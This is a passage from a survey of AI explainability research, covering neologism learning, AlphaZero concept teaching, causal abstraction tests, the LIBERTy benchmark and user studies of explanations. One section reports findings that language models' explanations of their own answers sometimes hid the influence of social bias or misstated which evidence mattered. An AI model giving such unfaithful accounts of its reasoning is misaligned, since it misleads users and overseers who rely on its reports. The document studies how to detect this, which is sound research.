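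2. Collect questions and add a request for an answer of the new kind, such as "Give me a [new word] answer". Pair each with a response that shows the concept and an ordinary one that doesn't.
3. Train only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first response than the second. Everything else in the model stays the same.
4. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of such answers.
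5. Put the synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word, and measure whether it has the same effect. The researchers call this *plug-in evaluation*.

The researchers tried seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. A stronger model wrote the training examples, three for each of 700 questions, and they tested the words on 100 other questions. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples each prompt closed. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so closing 98% of that gap means answers of about two sentences.

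| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The long descriptions did nearly as well on average, which is more surprising because nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words.

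To produce each of those descriptions, however, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions, with and without the new word, and had a stronger model condense the answers into a single description. The stronger model may have based its description on how Gemma wrote rather than on the content of its answers. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was a request for random words, strings of characters and broken sentences. It had a larger effect than the new word, presumably because gibberish counts as a wrong answer. A fluent answer with a false date is also wrong, and a single score for wrongness doesn't distinguish it from gibberish. To show that a description and a word mean the same thing, a tester would need to compare several properties of the answers.

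### Synonyms that work only for machines

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, its list included "lack". They asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they affect a model's behaviour in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning.

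A machine-only synonym used as an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do, but users learn nothing from it. Plug-in evaluation can't detect this failure because it tests the description only on a model, so a person has to read the description too.

Some of the odd synonyms may reflect the word that training started from more than anything the model learned. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for an "accurate" answer was even enough on its own to close 27% of the gap for short answers. A fairer test would train each concept from several starting words and keep only the synonyms that recur. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, because the starting word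 in that case was also "accurate", which has a different meaning.

These experiments don't show that new words are necessary, because most of the concepts they tested already had names. A further test used five concepts that were more complex, such as words related to islands. For four of them, the new word did about as well as a plain description.

One concept had no ordinary name: answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With examples in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time, compared with 67% with a trained word. When the answers also had to be short and full of numbers, the combined score was 0.39 with examples and 0.48 with three trained words. New words therefore seem most useful when a concept is hard to describe in existing words. But this experiment tested only whether the word controlled the model, not whether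 a person could learn what the answers have in common.

New words can cause problems for models as well. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word with a recent near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

### Teaching people a model's concepts

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Hewitt and colleagues cite. The study involved four chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

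AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and several lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in one of its layers such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the layer's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Such a direction may represent the reason for the choice. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

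They then applied two filters to the candidates. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of them. The second kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both.

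The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because an idea that is rare in human games may still be familiar to players. The grandmasters did describe some of the ideas as new or unnatural. In one example, a bishop move provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns. The researchers acknowledge that this idea is known, but say the queen sacrifice that the move prepares may be new.

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

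| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have become used to AlphaZero's general style without learning the particular concepts. The researchers checked for this with the program they used as a student, which improved less when they trained it on random AlphaZero positions. A group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have provided the same check for people.

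Players didn't learn some of the concepts, including one about using extra space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

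The researchers taught the concepts by example, without naming them, and separately linked them to known ideas such as space and recapture. The study therefore supports the belief, shared by both sides of the argument about words, that people can learn concepts from a machine, but it doesn't show whether a new word would help. To find out, researchers could teach one group of players with examples alone and another with the same examples and a name for each concept.

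## Testing whether the explanation is true of the system

Suppose an analyst studies a new version of the bank-statement network. She concludes that it infers whether an applicant has a steady job, and approves everyone with a steady job and low debts. She also finds an internal variable that seems to represent "steady job". Her account is short and usually predicts the network's decision correctly, but, as with the unit labelled "unsteady job", only an intervention can show whether the variable affects the decision.

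She therefore has to change the variable inside the network and see whether the decision changes as her account predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a theory of such comparisons, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

### When a simple model matches a network

The analyst's account is a small causal model with three variables: job, debt and decision. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition for such a model to match a network:

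τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the simple model, and Run means computing the values of all the variables. The intervention i on the network corresponds to the intervention ω(i) on the simple model. As before, τ translates the network's variables into concepts. We can apply i to the network, run it and translate the result, or apply ω(i) to the simple model and run that. The two results must agree for every intervention under consideration. This is the earlier test with an intervention added.

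The intervention makes the test much stronger. In the earlier example, the self-driving car always stopped when it should, but its variables for "pedestrian" and "red light" were swapped. In a scene with a pedestrian and a green light, we can set the variable named "pedestrian" to its empty-road value. The simple model predicts that the car will go. Instead the car stops, which exposes the swap, because the variable named "red light" is the one that detected the pedestrian.

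In 2019, the computer scientists Beckers and Halpern published a stricter definition, *constructive abstraction*, which requires each concept to have its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. A group can represent a concept that none of its members represents alone. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two units that compare the numbers x₁ and x₂. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the numbers are equal, both units are 0. If they differ, exactly one is 0, so only the pair shows whether the numbers are equal.

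### Copying a variable from one run to another

The usual test for a match is an *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal variable from one run of the network into another. Suppose Ana has no steady job and low debts, while Ben has a steady job and high debts. The network refuses both.

1. Run the network on Ben's statements and record the variable that supposedly carries "steady job".
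2. Run the network on Ana's statements, but replace her value of that variable with Ben's. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
3. Make the same change in the simple model. Ana now has a steady job and low debts, so the model predicts approval.
4. Compare the two decisions.

If the network approves Ana, the approval can't have come from Ben's run as a whole, because the network refused him too. Copying also ensures that the variable takes a value that a real input produced, whereas the network might never produce a value the analyst made up.

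Suppose she carries out 100 swaps between randomly chosen applicants.

| Prediction of the simple model | Swaps | Network agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | 40 | 23 |
| The decision stays the same | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

A variable with no effect on anything would score 60%, because the decision would never change, so the total of 83% is less good than it looks. Only 23 of the 40 informative swaps match, or 57.5%. With so few swaps, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 71%. The analyst should therefore report the two rows separately and choose more pairs like Ana and Ben.

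Some of the 60 swaps in the other row can still be useful. Suppose Clara has a steady job and low debts, and the network approves her. Copying "steady job" from Ben should change nothing, since he also has a steady job. If the network now refuses her, the variable must carry something else that differs between them, perhaps his high debt.

The 17 mismatches may show what is wrong with the account. If many of the source applicants were permanent employees on commission, the variable may represent whether pay dates are regular, not whether the job is steady. The analyst can test this by copying the variable's value from such an employee to Ana, whose pay dates are irregular. The job account predicts approval, while the pay-date account predicts another refusal. The analyst can learn more from a few swaps like this, where the two accounts predict different results, than from hundreds where they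 predict the same result.

### Searching for the right direction

The analyst was lucky to find a single variable to copy. Networks usually spread a concept over many units that also carry other things, so researchers search for a direction in a layer. The standard method is *distributed alignment search*, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe in detail:

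1. Choose a simple model, a layer of the network and the number of directions that may carry the concept.
2. Start with any rotation of the layer, which describes the same activity along new axes. Assign the concept to the first axis, or to the first few.
3. Pick two inputs. Use the simple model to work out what the output should be after a swap.
4. Rotate the layer's activity for both inputs, copy the values on the chosen axes from one to the other, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
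5. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the simple model's. Repeat with many pairs, leaving the network itself unchanged.
6. Measure how often the outputs agree on new pairs. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and the search has found the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ana's activity is (5, 0), which has a strength of 0.6 × 5 = 3 in that direction. Ben's is (0, 10), which has a strength of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Copying Ben's strength to Ana means moving her activity 8 − 3 = 5 steps in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (8, 4). Her activity at right angles to that direction stays the same.

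Geiger and colleagues report a success for this method. They trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. Psychologists have given the same task to children and chimpanzees. An obvious solution is to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements. The researchers initially found no groups of units that carried these judgements, but they found both judgements after rotating the layer's activations.

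However, the search adjusts the rotation until the swaps come out as the simple model predicts, so a high score on the training pairs proves little. For new pairs, how much a high score proves depends on the flexibility of the map from activity to concepts.

### A map that can fit anything

A rotation is a very limited map. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The proof assumes that the network does the task correctly and is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every input leaves a distinct pattern in each layer, and that each layer can be put into a state that leads to any desired output.

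Under these assumptions, the map itself can identify both inputs from their patterns, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the layer into a state that produces this output. The network's outputs after swaps then match the algorithm's perfectly, even if the network never computes anything like the algorithm's variables.

The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. The map also fitted small trained models that had never learned the task, but less accurately.

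One model with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) first showed some ability to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training. A rotation came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and the rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

These results refute the common argument that an algorithm must describe a network if some map makes all the swaps match, but they do not show that every map is equally suspect. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. For one deliberately implausible algorithm, even the flexible maps that the researchers trained scored only about 50% on a simpler network, probably because the maps were still too small.

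### Replies to the objection

Sutter and colleagues offer one reply themselves. When they tested the flexible map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned about particular names rather than the order of names in general. New pairs that reuse material from the training pairs, such as names, are therefore a weak test.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a loose definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but they deny that every such match explains something. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a contrived match is unlikely to do that.

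They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps (which include rotations) helped predict how models would handle variants of a task. The basic task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and one variant gave the prices in Turkish lira. This reply suits explanations for users, because an applicant wants to know what the network would do with statements it has not been given.

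Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily read off a quantity that lies along a straight direction, so such a direction is a natural place for a concept. But a network may store some concepts in a more complicated way, and researchers have found clear examples in small networks trained to repeat sequences. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable like this, though a search restricted to linear maps would miss such a variable.

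### When even a simple map misleads

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a linear map can also produce false matches. The paper's example is a false grammar rule in which words for men take singular verbs and words for women take plural ones, as in "the man is" and "the woman are".

A hypothetical network has two internal variables. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the verb, with "is" below 0 and "are" above 0. It is −0.5 for both a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman, because both subjects are singular. An experimenter then copies activity from one sentence to the other along the direction halfway between the two variables.

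| Swap | Before | After | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "woman" to "man" | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are |
| From "man" to "woman" | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is |

Both swaps agree with the false rule. The direction picks up the difference in gender from one variable and passes it to the other, which controls the verb. No such link exists when the network runs normally. *Parasite Features* calls the result a *parasite feature* and proves that suitable linear maps can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs by the concept, another controls the output, and the separation is clear enough. A similar proof covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

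The grammar rule is plainly false, because the network writes "the woman is". A parasite feature is harder to spot when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. It might do this the way children learn to, by carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. To test this, the researchers copied the supposed "carry" variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into 27 + 64. If the model does carry, its answer should fall from 91 to 81.

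Rotations did not give a consistent match. The researchers then let the map also stretch and skew two of its axes, and the swaps worked well. Yet when they removed those two dimensions from the layer, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add. (It might have made up for the loss by other means, as language models sometimes do, so the researchers call this strong evidence and not proof.)

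They also found that they could make the same carrying signal shift answers by amounts other than 10. An algorithm that carries a one does not need such a link, so the map must have created it.

Not everyone accepts that such matches are illusions. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues objected to directions that draw on activity with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may partly overlap with such activity. *Parasite Features* therefore bases its argument on whether the two joined directions are related when the network runs normally. This criterion is better but harder to apply, because the researchers have no general test for it and rely on signs such as the result of removing the direction.

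Taken together, these findings suggest four limits for anyone who uses the search:

- Allow only a rotation and a few axes at first. If a more flexible map is needed, report how much the score depends on it.
- Test the finished map on new kinds of input, such as new names, other wording or applicants from another town.
- Run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and on a rule that is plainly false. If those scores are about as high, the map is doing the work.
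- Remove the direction and check that the network gets worse at the task.

Passing all four tests would give the bank good reason to tell Ana that a steady job affects the network's decision, but it would not prove that the simple model is the only one that fits.

### Changing one concept in the text

Many people who have to explain a system can't open it, because they reach it only through a company's website or software. They can still change the input. If an explanation gives "no steady job" as the main reason for a refusal, they can rewrite the application so that only the job changes and see what happens. The measured effect of the change is

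f(x̃) − f(x),

where x is the original text, x̃ is the rewritten one and f is the probability that the system gives to each possible output.

Suppose a language model reads letters from loan applicants, and gives one letter a 30% chance of approval.

| Change to the letter | New chance of approval | Measured effect | Effect according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 70% | +40 points | +35 points |
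| Low debt | 40% | +10 points | +45 points |

The explanation is nearly right about the job but badly wrong about the debt. It also wrongly ranks the debt above the job, so an applicant who followed it would start with her debt.

The first benchmark to test explanations in this way was CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022. It used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one of four concepts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CEBaB, many popular explanation methods estimated the effects poorly, often no better than a simple comparison between reviews with different concepts.

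Human rewriting has a weakness, which is that nobody knows exactly what else the writer changed. A person who edits a letter to mention a steady job may or may not also raise the income. Toker and colleagues avoid this by generating the texts from a structural causal model that they wrote themselves:

1. Draw a value for each concept from the model's equations, and record the background terms.
2. Choose an invented author and an outline taken from real texts. Have GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, write a text that fits them and the concepts.
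3. Change one concept, keep the background terms fixed, and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write the new version with the same author and outline, and with no randomness in its choice of words.

These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction, applied to whole documents. The benchmark has about 3,200 pairs of texts, in which a model has to predict violence against nurses from interviews, diseases from symptom descriptions, or the quality of job applicants from personal statements.

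Toker and colleagues score an explanation method on the size of its errors and on how often it puts two effects in the right order. The error for each effect is an average of three distances between the true and the estimated change. In the loan example, the error would be 0.05 for the job and 0.33 for the debt. Guessing the order would score about 0.5.

| How the method estimates an effect | Error (0 is best) | Order (1 is best) |
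|---|---|---|
| Compare with a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Compare with a text that has similar concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Compare with a text of similar meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept inside the model | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The scores are averages over up to five models, though erasure was tested only on the disease texts and on models whose internals are open. Even the best method's typical error is about as large as the invented mistake over the debt. Its results also vary widely between models. For a small classifier trained on the same task, the error was 0.16 and the order was right 88% of the time, compared with 0.48 and 70% for GPT-4o. The method uses a small trained model to find similar texts, so it probably suits systems that resemble that model.

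The poor result for rewriting is surprising because rewriting had beaten the comparison methods on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model is good at imitating human edits, which were CEBaB's standard of truth. Under their own standard, changing one concept can also change others. A method's rank therefore depends partly on what the benchmark counts as changing a concept, so anyone choosing a method should use a benchmark that matches what their users want to know.

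LIBERTy's effects are exact only within its invented world. LIBERTy does not claim that its causal graphs match the real world, and GPT-4o wrote every text. The results are better evidence of which methods fail under controlled conditions than of how well any of them will work in real applications.

### What the sensitivity scores can't show

The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they had not trained on these texts, react less than the trained models, especially to race, gender and age. They think the developers' efforts to reduce bias may be the cause.

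Their figures support this only in part. In the nurse interviews, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o than on any other model (0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484 in the data). Also, a model that never trained on these invented texts can't be expected to reproduce their patterns, whether or not anyone has reduced its bias.

In the job-applicant data, changing the gender also changes things such as education and work experience, so the output of a model that ignores gender would still change. To detect discrimination, the tester has to change the gender alone, as with the job entry on the loan form.

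### Testing the reasons a model gives for itself

People increasingly get explanations by asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply may only predict what a person would say, as Christiano and colleagues warned, but rewriting the input can test it:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer and its stated reasons.
2. List the concepts in the case, and mark those that the reasons present as important.
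3. Rewrite the case to change one concept at a time, and measure how often the answer changes.
4. Compare the concepts that changed the answer with those the model gave as reasons.

Matton and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2025, using a second language model to do the rewriting. They found that a model's explanations sometimes hid the influence of social bias and, on some medical questions, were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

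Suppose someone runs the test on 100 loan letters that a chatbot has assessed.

| Concept | Explanations that give it as a reason | Answers that change when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 90 | 40 |
| High debt | 80 | 5 |
| Neighbourhood | 0 | 15 |

The last row shows the most serious problem, because the neighbourhood affects some decisions and no applicant hears about it. In LIBERTy's job-applicant data, the three concepts with the largest effect on GPT-4o's ratings were work experience, education and race. Both explanation methods shown for that case identified work experience and education but missed race. If GPT-4o's own explanations also left out race, a reader couldn't notice the omission.

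The row for debt may mean that the chatbot cites debt because people expect to hear it. It may also mean that high debt is part of the cause even though changing it alone doesn't alter the decision, as with the first lender's applicant. Before calling a stated reason false, a tester should therefore change concepts in pairs, or measure the probability of approval as well as the final answer.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If 4 of the 100 answers change when the tester repeats the questions unaltered, then 5 changes when the debt is altered are almost no evidence that debt affects the answers. The tester should run each version several times and compare the changes with this background rate.

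### Signs of an unfaithful explanation

A failed test can have several causes, and each points to a different repair.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps match overall but not when the decision should change | The variable does little, or only partly matches the concept | Look for what the mismatches have in common |
| Swaps change decisions that should stay the same | The variable carries another concept too | Use fewer axes, or add the other concept to the simple model |
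| The match disappears with new names or wording | The map has learned particular examples | Train it on more varied inputs, or use a simpler map |
| The search also succeeds on an untrained network or a false rule | The map is doing the computation | Restrict the map and discard the result |
| Swaps control the output, but removing the direction does no harm | The map has joined unrelated directions, or the network has a backup | Test each direction separately |
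| A stated reason has no effect when it changes | The reason is invented, or others were enough without it | Change concepts in pairs |
| A concept changes the output, but the explanation omits it | The vocabulary lacks the concept, or the explanation hides it | Add the concept and ask again |
| The effects are in the right order but the wrong size | The method can rank concepts but not measure them | Give users the ranking without the numbers |

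Someone who can only send inputs to a system can check for the last three signs. Checking for the other five requires access to the system's internal variables, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have.

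## Testing whether users understand the explanation

An explanation can pass every test on the network and still leave an applicant with a false belief. Suppose the bank has established that its network refuses people whose pay dates are irregular, and tells a refused applicant so. She may conclude that she needs a permanent job, or that the bank thinks she can't manage money. Only a study with people can show which conclusions applicants draw. Such studies measure four different things:

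| Measure | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these explanations do you find more useful? |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand this decision, from 1 to 7? |
| Prediction | Would the lender approve this other applicant? |
| Success at a task | What should this applicant change to get the loan? |

The first two are the easiest to collect, but they are weak evidence that anyone has understood anything.

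### Why liking an explanation proves little

People often believe they understand things that they can't explain, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings started high, fell when people tried to explain each device step by step, and fell further when they faced a practical question, such as how to pick the lock. In 2021 Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion among users of a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. An applicant who feels sure she understands why she was refused a loan may therefore be wrong.

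One explanation can also satisfy users more than another without helping them understand the system any better, so measuring satisfaction alone can be misleading. In 2023 Warren and colleagues tested explanations of a system that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. Some participants read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less, while others read that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. The counterfactuals produced more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation improved participants' predictions of the system's decisions equally.

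Another problem is that people who compare explanations usually can't check which one is true. "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you" sounds helpful, and the first lender's applicant might well prefer it to a longer explanation that is correct.

Predictions are harder to get right by luck, but the choice of test cases matters. Suppose a participant wrongly believes that the first lender looks only at debt. She would still predict the decision correctly for six of the eight possible forms, so she would average 75% on a test that draws forms at random. She would be wrong only about an applicant with a job, a high income and a high debt, whom the lender approves, and one with no job, a low income and a low debt, whom it refuses, so she would score zero on a test made up of those two forms.

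### Which explanations people choose

Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to choose between explanations of why a game-playing agent had rejected another plan. In a group of 20, 19 students preferred an explanation built from concepts, such as a skull on the left, to a plain statement of which action had failed and where. In another group of 20, 16 preferred a concept explanation of a costly plan to a list of what each step cost. If the students in the second group had chosen at random, 16 or more would have preferred the concept explanation only about six times in 1,000.

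These students chose the explanations even though the plain statements were shorter. But the plain statements gave no reason for the failure or the cost, so the result mainly shows that people prefer a reason to none. On average, the students rated the completeness of their chosen explanations at only 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues ran a harder comparison, in which every explanation gave a reason and followed the same sentence pattern. They showed 189 adults in the United States and Canada three short clips of simulated motorway driving. After an action such as a lane change, each person ranked seven explanations of it. Four came from the researchers' causal method and three from earlier methods that use rules of thumb.

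People tended to prefer a causal explanation to one from an earlier method when both cited the same kind of information. In one case, the earlier method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The order of preference was much the same regardless of gender, age or how often people drove.

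Viewers also ranked an earlier method that cited facts about the situation above causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. An explanation can therefore rank low because it cites a planner's rewards, even if the causal model behind it is correct. The rankings don't show whether people understood the planner, though. Viewers saw only the clip, so they would probably have ranked a false explanation just as high if it sounded equally sensible.

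Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had one group of people write explanations and another group rate them. They made 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, and 54 people explained what a blue car did in seven of them. The questions covered why the car had acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then each rated 13 of the 986 explanations. The researchers averaged the ratings for detail, satisfaction and completeness into a quality score.

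Counterfactual explanations scored slightly lower than the other two kinds. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage over counterfactuals was 0.10 for influences and 0.09 for goals. The best predictor of an explanation's score was how much raters thought it mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question its writer had answered. Most explanations (73%) mixed at least two kinds.

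People preferred counterfactuals for the drink-driving system but not for the car. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat something as complex as a self-driving car as an agent with purposes, whereas the earlier studies used very simple systems. Two features of the car study could also account for the difference. First, the people who wrote the explanations knew where the car was heading but the raters did not, so explanations that mentioned the goal gave raters new information. Second, people answering the counterfactual question only had to describe a different scene, not give a reason. One wrote that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people who were crossing, and raters scored this answer 2.13 out of 5.

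A preference measured on one system is a poor guide to preferences on another. "We refused you to limit our losses" gives the purpose of a refusal and is probably true, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

### What people can do after an explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues also measured success at a task. Students played a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box, a rule they had to discover. They had three minutes, and the fastest could win a bonus. Whenever a student tried an impossible action, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group saw explanations that named the missing condition. The other saw *saliency maps*, which highlight parts of the picture, and was told that an AI player would focus on those parts. The highlighted area always included the switch.

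| Explanation | People | Average time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The group with saliency maps took about three times as long but only about one and a half times as many steps. They spent more than twice as long on each step, perhaps because they were trying to work out what the highlighting meant. This is good evidence that words can convey a hidden rule faster than a highlighted picture. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those students did not report looking at the explanation. If more people ignored one kind of explanation because it was unhelpful, leaving them out would make that kind look better than it was.

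The result is about the rules of a game, not the decisions of an AI system. The students played the game themselves, and the explanation told them almost exactly what to do next. An applicant refused a loan would also benefit from an explanation that direct, but a study of that benefit would have to ask her about the lender.

Madumal and colleagues came closer to testing understanding of an AI system. In their StarCraft II experiment with 120 people, each group received a different kind of explanation and then predicted what the agent would do. The causal explanations led to better predictions and greater satisfaction than the alternatives, but had no statistically significant effect on trust.

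An explanation that people understand ought to lower their trust in a system that makes bad decisions, so the lack of an effect on trust doesn't count against the explanations. The prediction result is more important, but it has two possible causes. People may have learned how the agent chooses, or they may have learned how to play StarCraft well and assumed that the agent would too. To tell these apart, a tester could include situations in which the agent has a bad habit that no sensible player would share.

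In another test of this sort, chess grandmasters solved puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's concepts. The puzzles measured what the grandmasters could do with a concept rather than how much they liked it.

A bank that wants to test its own explanations could combine these methods:

1. Divide participants at random into three groups. Show all of them some past decisions. Give the second group true explanations as well, and the third group false ones that sound plausible.
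2. Have everyone predict the decisions for new applicants, including cases where the true and false explanations lead to different answers.
3. Ask what a refused applicant should change, then make that change and run the system again.
4. Ask people to explain a decision in their own words, and note every cause they mention that the explanation did not.
5. Ask how satisfied they are, and finally tell the third group the truth.

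The first group shows how much people can work out from the decisions alone. The third shows whether satisfaction scores can help the bank choose between explanations. If people given false explanations are as satisfied as people given true ones, the bank can ignore the scores when it chooses.

### Reading causes into a label

The fourth step matters because readers add their own assumptions to an explanation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labels a photograph of a cat as a carnivore. The explanation is "whiskers", a concept that a concept classifier detected inside the network. A reader will probably assume that the network responded to the cat's whiskers. But long blades of grass may have triggered the concept, in which case the network will also label other animals as carnivores when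 they stand in long grass. The reader will then make wrong predictions, even though "whiskers" correctly describes the network's internal variables.

Jacovi and colleagues trace such mistakes to missing parts of a causal story. A full story covers what in the input affected the system, how the system represented it, and what would have happened otherwise. It also includes causes that affected the outcome without changing what the system represented. In their example, a self-driving car crashes because dirt on its camera made it misread a speed limit of 20 km/h as 50, and because it then hit a bump that it couldn't detect. Only the dirt changed what the car represented, so cleaning the camera would prevent the misreading but not the bump's effect.

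Common kinds of explanation leave out different parts, and readers fill the gaps with guesses:

- A concept label gives the representation but not its cause, as with the whiskers.
- A highlighted word gives the cause but not the representation. If "Mexican" is the important word in "Best Mexican I've ever had!", a reader can't tell whether "Indian" or "fish" in its place would change the result.
- A similar example from the training data may give neither. Someone who sees a picture of a tiger as the reason for calling a cat a carnivore may think that stripes matter, or that the whole cat family does.

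The bank's label "unsteady job" has the same gap as the whiskers example. The applicant will look for the cause in her contract, but the cause is her irregular pay dates. A fuller explanation would be: "Our system treated your income as unreliable because your salary arrived on irregular dates. If it had arrived on the same date each month, we would have approved you." This gives her the cause, the representation and the alternative, so she has less to guess.

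People also tend to attribute human thinking to machines. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without AI training did this, especially when the explanation was in ordinary language. The driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues may show the same tendency. When participants were asked only to describe what the car did, 138 of 361 answers referred to its goals or intentions. An applicant who reads "Our system treated your income as unreliable" could therefore imagine a loan officer weighing up her character. The bank could reduce this risk by describing the calculation more plainly, for example with "irregular pay dates lowered your score".

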